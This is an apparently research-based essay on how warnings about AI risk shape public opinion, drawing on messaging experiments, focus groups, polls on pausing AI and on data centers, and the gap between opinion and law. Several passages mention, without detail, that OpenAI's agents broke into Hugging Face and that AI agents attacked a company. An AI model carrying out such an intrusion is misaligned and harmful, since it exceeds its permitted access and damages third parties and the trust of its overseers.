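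Their own results fit the first reason poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Yet messages about weapons and children both beat messages about existential risk. The researchers argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That argument supports the third reason, but it also implies that a message about mass death can persuade people.

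Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, tests the first reason more directly. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The fearful article raised perceptions of existential risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the share among those who read nothing. The fearful article also raised support for a six-month pause on some AI development the most, although the question summarized different opinions about a pause.

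Readers of the fearful article reported slightly stronger intentions than the control group to read more about AI risk and talk about it, although they found the article less credible, which offset part of the effect. This suggests that thoughts of death don't simply make people reject the message, since the article would then have had little effect or backfired. But these readers had agreed to take part in a study. Someone scrolling through the news can skip a frightening headline, so avoidance might limit how many people a warning reaches, even if it works on those who read it.

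All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. But readers who felt hopeful were less inclined to support a pause. A campaigner who describes promising safety research might therefore win support for a regulator while making people less willing to stop development.

Johanna advises caution because the study tested many outcomes without strong hypotheses. One reader also pointed out that the study used only one article for each emotion, so other differences between the articles could explain the results.

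The evidence on exponential growth bias is weaker. The public tends to forecast less AI progress than experts do, which is consistent with this bias but could have many other causes. The bias should also make warnings about jobs less effective, since most jobs are at risk only if AI keeps improving, but those warnings were the most effective. Researchers could test the idea by showing half of their respondents a simple chart of how quickly AI has improved, then asking all of them whether they support a pause.

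### Executives and a real attack

Focus groups offer some support for the idea that people need something concrete. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), groups of conservative and liberal men and women listened to scripts about AI and turned a dial up or down to show how much they liked each sentence. In the July script, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

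In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded speculative to participants in July now seemed plausible. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable" but doesn't give a figure.

The focus groups can't show how much the messenger matters, because the second script also changed the argument and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Engagious also didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. A proper test would use the same warning each time and vary only who gave it, for example Amodei, a retired general or a local pastor.

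In the July groups, people supported six policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. These included requiring companies to have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis, government testing of AI systems, and mandatory reporting of incidents. Conservatives were more open to such specific measures than to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

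Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which promised rapid improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of these claims. That suggests medical benefits may be a weak argument against caution when they sound miraculous. A story about one patient saved by a drug that AI discovered could be much more convincing, for the same reason that a real attack was more convincing than a prediction.

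Conservatives worried more than liberals about China, and some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China. Most of these men favored a binding international agreement.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares made the book's case for 13 minutes, talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who filled in surveys both before and after the event.

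Both surveys asked people to choose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies were largely left alone. The median answer was already 40–60% before the event and rose to 60–80% afterward, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because the ranges are wide, a few people changing their answers can move the median a long way. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 didn't change their answer.

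| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers appear the easiest to persuade, but this may be because the organizers asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who had just learned a lot may have realized how little they knew beforehand, while those who learned nothing new may have felt like experts. Asking before the event would have avoided this problem. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to show a trend.

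The starting estimate was very high. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although they weren't told to assume that companies would be left alone. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are probably unusually worried, or at least unusually interested. The results show that such people can become more worried in about an hour, even when they hear counterarguments, but they can't show how people who would never attend would react.

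Nothing outside the room is likely to have changed people's minds during that hour. The lack of a control group matters mainly because some of the audience may have wanted to please the speaker, or thought that a higher number was now the expected answer. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces this risk. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if many of them left because they were unimpressed, the true shift was smaller.

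Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. These figures don't show how many people wanted AI delayed, because someone can agree with the statement without wanting a delay. The heads of three AI companies signed it in 2023. A stronger study would randomly assign half of the interested people to a different talk and, a month later, ask both groups about a pause.

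### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Some critics objected that open letters about extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants saw five headlines about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none.

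The headlines about catastrophic risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is roughly equivalent to one person in four moving up by a point. In every group of the third experiment, people still considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

In the second experiment, people who saw the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only sign that the headlines distracted people from those harms. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. Worrying about catastrophe therefore doesn't seem to make people worry much less about immediate harms.

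*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that immediate harms and extinction risk could compete for money, experts or time in parliament. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the wider claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms, because attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside such talk.

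### Safety, treaties and the test of time

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to test which features make people prefer one AI policy to another. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals that varied at random in three ways: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

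Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first. Making the rules international added only about three points on average. People in China preferred national rules, and people in the United States had no clear preference. This is discouraging for supporters of a treaty to slow AI, because those two countries matter most. But the proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people might feel differently about superintelligence. International rules were most popular for warfare, where one country's decisions most obviously endanger others.

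Favoring safety is not the same as favoring delay, and the experiment did not specify how much innovation people would lose. Respondents with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety less strongly than others. Politicians who mostly hear from such people may underestimate how much the wider public wants caution.

All of these studies measured opinions soon after people saw a message or proposal. The best evidence on whether such effects last comes from other political subjects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with AI models that tried to persuade them. A month later, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained. If the same were true of AI risk, a ten-point rise in support for a pause would shrink to about four points after a month. The conversations were also 41%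 to 52% more persuasive than written messages from the same models, which suggests a chance to ask questions may have helped at Harvard.

It is less clear whether opposing arguments would cancel the effects. Kestin's objections didn't stop the Harvard audience from becoming more worried on average, but Soares spoke first and answered every challenge. Hoes and Gilardi showed hopeful and frightening headlines to different people, so their experiments can't show what happens when the same person sees both. In a real campaign over a pause, voters would hear both sides many times.

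### When people have time to deliberate

In a *Deliberative Poll*, organizers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, then survey them again. Stanford CDDRL, a research center on democracy, describes one that included a control group and covered the use of AI in resettling refugees, helping people on welfare find work, and parole decisions. Participants became more supportive of using AI after learning about these cases, which suggests that more information doesn't always make people more cautious.

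Other deliberations have also dealt far more with how people use AI than with how fast companies should develop it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people. A month later, 503 Americans and Indians discussed AI agents in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft and other companies, according to Stanford FSI.

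EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of Switzerland drew up 20 proposals centered on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. Human control could include an off switch, but it doesn't require a delay. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly in Britain. Such an assembly could consider the harder question of how long people would wait for new medicines in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. Its members would have time to form real opinions, unlike many people answering a poll.

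### Plain warnings or everyday harms?

Campaigners disagree about how to use this evidence. Soares and Yudkowsky put extinction in the title of their book. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, wants a mass global movement for safe AI and reports that short explainers raised concern and support for regulation in a pilot study with only 100 participants. The randomized experiments also offer some support for plain warnings, since people who read about catastrophe became more worried and, in Johanna's study, more supportive of a pause.

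Trippenbach and colleagues would begin with concerns about jobs, children and relationships. They think a movement built around catastrophic risk would be hard to create and might backfire. In their view, anger over a child harmed by a chatbot could lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help with larger dangers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental movement.

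They admit that politicians could instead satisfy people with age limits on chatbots and do nothing more. The environmental comparison shows the problem too. The scrubbers that power stations fitted to reduce acid rain removed sulfur but left the carbon dioxide that warms the planet. Similarly, a law could fully protect children from chatbots and have no effect on the training of the next frontier model.

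Whether campaigners should talk about jobs and children or about losing control of AI probably depends on the policy. Most voters already support an off switch, and Engagious found that this support didn't require any fear of catastrophe. Campaigners for an off switch therefore mainly need people to care enough to act, and stories about jobs and children could be enough to do that. A halt to frontier AI is harder to justify with those stories, because retraining or parental controls would be a more obvious answer. Many voters who support a halt also choose safety standards instead when a pollster offers them. To keep those voters, campaigners have to explain why standards wouldn't be enough, which is difficult without talking about losing control of AI.

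Campaigners can also combine messages about present harms and catastrophe. Engagious recommends starting with present harms, moving on to the Hugging Face attack, and only then discussing catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it. This is more candid than campaigning only on present harms. People who joined a campaign about jobs might feel deceived if they later learned that its leaders were mainly worried about extinction.

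An experiment could measure how much support for a pause on training more powerful models remains after the concern behind it is addressed. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a message about either jobs or extinction, then ask whether they supported a pause. Next, they would tell everyone that the government had guaranteed new jobs for displaced workers, and ask again. If support fell from 60% to 45% in the jobs group but stayed at 60% in the extinction group, a campaign that relied on jobs could lose a quarter of its supporters if the government made such a guarantee.

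## Have events and campaigns moved opinion, and has opinion moved policy?

Americans became more negative about AI between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Their views then barely changed as AI agents attacked a company, a researcher resigned in alarm and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace. Opinion moved much more on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, and some states have stopped approving new ones. Public support for slowing AI itself has produced no similar visible change in policy.

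### What repeated questions show

The safest way to tell whether opinion has moved is to repeat a question in the same way. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a national survey. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a yearly survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University. Quinnipiac University has asked three times about harm in daily life.

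| Repeated question | Results |
|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% in February–March 2026, 39% in June–July |
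| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% in February–March 2026, 68% in June–July |
| Oppose new data centers in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49% in February–March 2026, 61% in June–July |

In the Bentley-Gallup series, negative views of AI rose in 2026, but the rise mostly reversed an earlier improvement and left Americans as a whole no more negative than in 2023. Among adults under 30, however, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024 and 47% in 2026.

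The share of Quinnipiac respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, and the share with no opinion fell by seven. Much of the rise may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion rather than from former optimists.

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, so its results depend less than usual on who happened to answer. The small changes in views on AI's impact and on regulation could easily be chance, but the 12-point rise in opposition to data centers is hard to explain that way. The second wave ended on 19 July, probably too early to capture much reaction to that month's attack on Hugging Face.

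Quinnipiac's series spans the attack and the September calls for a slowdown. Opinion on harm shifted gradually for a year and then held steady. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin on the change between the two polls is about 4.7 points, so the true figure for harm is unlikely to have risen by more than about three points.

But the question is about daily life, and someone could start wanting frontier AI slowed while still expecting chatbots to help with their emails. Quinnipiac asked in September whether companies should pause or slow down, but did not ask this in March. Support for a slowdown could have jumped without showing up in any of these series.

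### Why 71% in May and 64% in September don't show a fall

An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and an AP-NORC poll in September found 64%. The 7-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce, since the combined margin of error is about 4.5 points, but it doesn't show whether people became calmer.

YouGov's figure fell six points in three weeks after it changed its question, so a seven-point gap between two pollsters with different questions and panels is not surprising. If YouGov's first May question produces a figure eight points higher than AP-NORC's question would on the same day, AP-NORC would have found 63% in May, and its 64% in September would mean that worry had risen.

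### Incidents, jobs, personal use or the news?

Quinnipiac found no more pessimism in September than in March, which suggests that incidents and resignations didn't have a large effect on public opinion. One reason may be that many people never heard the news. Most people in Engagious' August focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack. Coxon's resignation post spread widely, but some of the people who saw it were probably already worried.

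Incidents could also change what people fear without making them more negative overall. The Pulse of NH reported that in an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger listed. The news from July may have raised this fear, but a single poll can't show whether fewer people worried about hacking beforehand.

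Fear for jobs fits the timing better. Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and pessimism about daily life rose too. But the Bentley-Gallup series suggests that jobs can't be the whole explanation. From 2023 to 2025, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points, while the share expecting job losses barely changed, from 75% to 73%.

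The generations also differ less than this explanation would predict. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Gen Z and 66% of Baby Boomers expected fewer jobs, but Gen Z was slightly less likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life (55% compared with 58%).

People who use AI a lot are more hopeful about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. The gap remained after accounting for party, age, education, income and other characteristics. Growing use can't explain why opinion became more negative. The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the same year that Quinnipiac found more Americans expecting harm.

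The evidence that news coverage turned people against AI is weak. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. People who paid attention to news about the political or ethical side of new technologies were more supportive of AI research and its funding. They may have been more educated or more interested in technology to begin with, so this doesn't show that the news made them supportive. After accounting for people's use of AI, Annenberg found that having heard more about it didn't predict a less negative outlook. Neither survey rules out an effect from particular stories, such as a run of articles about layoffs.

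A slow decline over a year seems more likely to result from a gradual change, such as a worsening job outlook, than from any single event. But three polls a year can't separate causes that all grew at the same time. A pollster who asked the same question about a pause every week, along with what respondents had recently heard about AI, could learn much more about the effect of the next incident.

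### Do people oppose data centers in order to slow AI?

Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 9 and 13 October. Thirty-three percent saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, and 66% opposed building new data centers in the United States. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of those who opposed data centers did not see a high risk of extinction.

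Most opponents of data centers give reasons that have little to do with how powerful AI becomes. Quinnipiac University found in March that 72% of people who opposed a data center in their community cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Those were the only three options, so respondents could not say they wanted AI to slow down. In a poll covered by Semafor that gave people more freedom in their answers, half of opponents mentioned the drain on resources such as water and energy, 22% quality of life and about a fifth higher costs.

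Some opponents of data centers object to AI itself. *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (UMass Poll, 2026) lists general distrust of AI and the industry among the reasons people gave, along with the environment, land use and utility bills. *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (Cawley, 2026) covers a New York Times/Siena poll in which 18% cited distrust of AI. The share who oppose data centers in order to slow AI is probably lower, since people can distrust an industry without wanting to delay its products.

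The Annenberg survey offers the best evidence that attitudes toward local data centers are separate from attitudes toward AI. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months, while views of AI hardly changed. Heavy users of AI were far less negative about it than people who never used it, yet 60% of them opposed a local data center, almost as many as the 64% of non-users.

Supporters of the MAGA movement show a similar split in a CNBC poll of registered voters from mid-October. According to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*, 27% of them wanted to pause advanced AI development until Congress sets rules, but 40% opposed a data center within ten miles of their home. So at least roughly 13% opposed the data center without wanting a pause.

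Many opponents of data centers seem to worry about the country's power supply and environment, not only about having one nearby. In the October poll, 72% opposed data centers locally and 66% opposed them nationally, whereas people who only wanted them built elsewhere would accept them nationally. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported that only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home.

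Some of the growing hostility comes from people learning what data centers are. The share of Americans who called them mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in August, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026). Over the same months, the share who had never heard of data centers fell from 25% to 12%. Among people who had heard of them, the share calling them mostly bad for the environment therefore rose from about 52% to 61%, an increase of nine points compared with 15 among all Americans.

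*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that support for statewide data center moratoriums softened when companies promised to cover electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. Covering electricity costs does nothing to slow AI, so that promise shouldn't sway people whose aim is delay. A politician who read opposition to data centers as a demand for slower AI would be mostly wrong, and could lose many supporters once companies started covering those costs.

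Blocking data centers could still delay AI by accident, since companies need them to train larger models. But it would be a clumsy way to delay AI, because a company refused a permit in one state can build in another, and a data center may be used mostly to answer ordinary questions rather than to train the next frontier model.

### Would anyone change their vote over AI?

In September, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) quotes a Quinnipiac analyst describing these candidates as wanting to "slow it down a bit". But a voter can prefer a candidate's position on AI and still vote for the opponent because of abortion, taxes or party loyalty.

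That is why *salience*, how much an issue matters to people compared with others, affects elections more than the size of a majority does. Data centers ranked low among voters' priorities in the New York Times/Siena poll. A conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented candidates, could measure the salience of AI. If the candidates' positions on AI changed only one choice in a hundred, real candidates could safely ignore the 71%.

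Many voters also have no party to reward. In October, 49% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI, the highest figure for any of the 13 issues Ipsos asked about. Democrats led Republicans 26% to 19%, after being roughly level with them in April. Quinnipiac found a bigger Democratic lead among voters, 42% to 29%, partly because it didn't offer "neither" as an answer and recorded "no difference" only if people volunteered it.

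Even so, AI entered the campaign for the midterm elections on 3 November. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that by March, supporters of fast development, including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. Much of the opposing pressure was about data centers, which drew protests in dozens of states. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, an article on the Czech site iDNES.cz that drew on The Washington Post, reported that AI and data centers had become important topics in close races for Ohio governor and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the White House on AI, especially from its support for data centers.

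Election results are a poor measure of what voters want done about AI. Five weeks before the vote, Democrats led 51% to 39% in Quinnipiac's poll on control of the House, and 61% of voters disapproved of Trump's performance. A Democrat who won after promising to restrain AI companies might have won just as easily without the promise. To estimate the effect of the promise, or of the donors' money, researchers would have to compare similar races where candidates did and didn't campaign on AI.

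### From opinion to law

Texas is the clearest case of policy following opinion. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had supported expanding data centers but imposed a statewide moratorium on new ones in August, after months of growing opposition. New York has also paused permits for large data centers. Neither decision is good evidence that support for slower AI has changed the law, because wanting to slow AI isn't the main reason people oppose data centers.

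Voters don't always follow their party's leaders, at least when they expect higher electricity bills. Republicans became more critical of data centers even though Trump has consistently supported building them and, as TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reported, accused communities that block construction of choosing poverty. Between January and August, the share of Republicans who called data centers mostly bad for the environment rose by 16 points, compared with 12 points among Democrats.

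The federal government has often moved against majority opinion on AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to block states from writing their own AI rules, and in March the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). That month, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Congress has not imposed a pause on advanced AI, though in October 52% of voters in the CNBC poll wanted one until Congress adopts safety rules. Another 32% wanted to continue so as not to fall behind China.

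Trump moved closer to the public's position with his September accord with AI companies and his November remarks about guardrails, though neither limited the speed of AI development. Public opinion may have contributed to the change, since two-thirds of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. But the Hugging Face attack, pressure from within the industry and talks with China could each explain the change without it.

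Much of the gap between opinion and law exists because few people base their vote on AI. Suppose 60,000 of a district's 100,000 voters want AI slowed, but only 1,000 would switch candidates over it. A donor who wants fast development offers to pay for advertisements about crime that would win 2,000 voters for a candidate who supports it. A candidate who cares only about winning should side with the donor, even though most voters disagree with the donor about AI.

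The people who would lose from a slowdown also have more reason to organize than those who would gain. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, so a short delay could cost each of them billions. A typical voter would gain a small, barely noticeable amount of safety, and would gain it even if other people did the campaigning.

Low polarization could help or hurt efforts to slow AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas, and AI regulation had the largest share answering "about the same", at 24%. A bill to slow AI could therefore attract votes from both parties. But if voters don't connect the issue with either party, neither party risks much by ignoring them.

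Disagreement about remedies also makes it easier for politicians to avoid delaying AI. Congress could protect jobs or set safety standards without delaying any frontier models, and this could satisfy many people who think AI is moving too fast. It could also do nothing and blame the lack of agreement.

Data centers are easier to oppose than training runs. Opponents can object to a particular building, and a town board or governor can refuse the permit. People who want to stop a training run usually don't know when or where it is happening, and it doesn't need a permit that officials could withhold.
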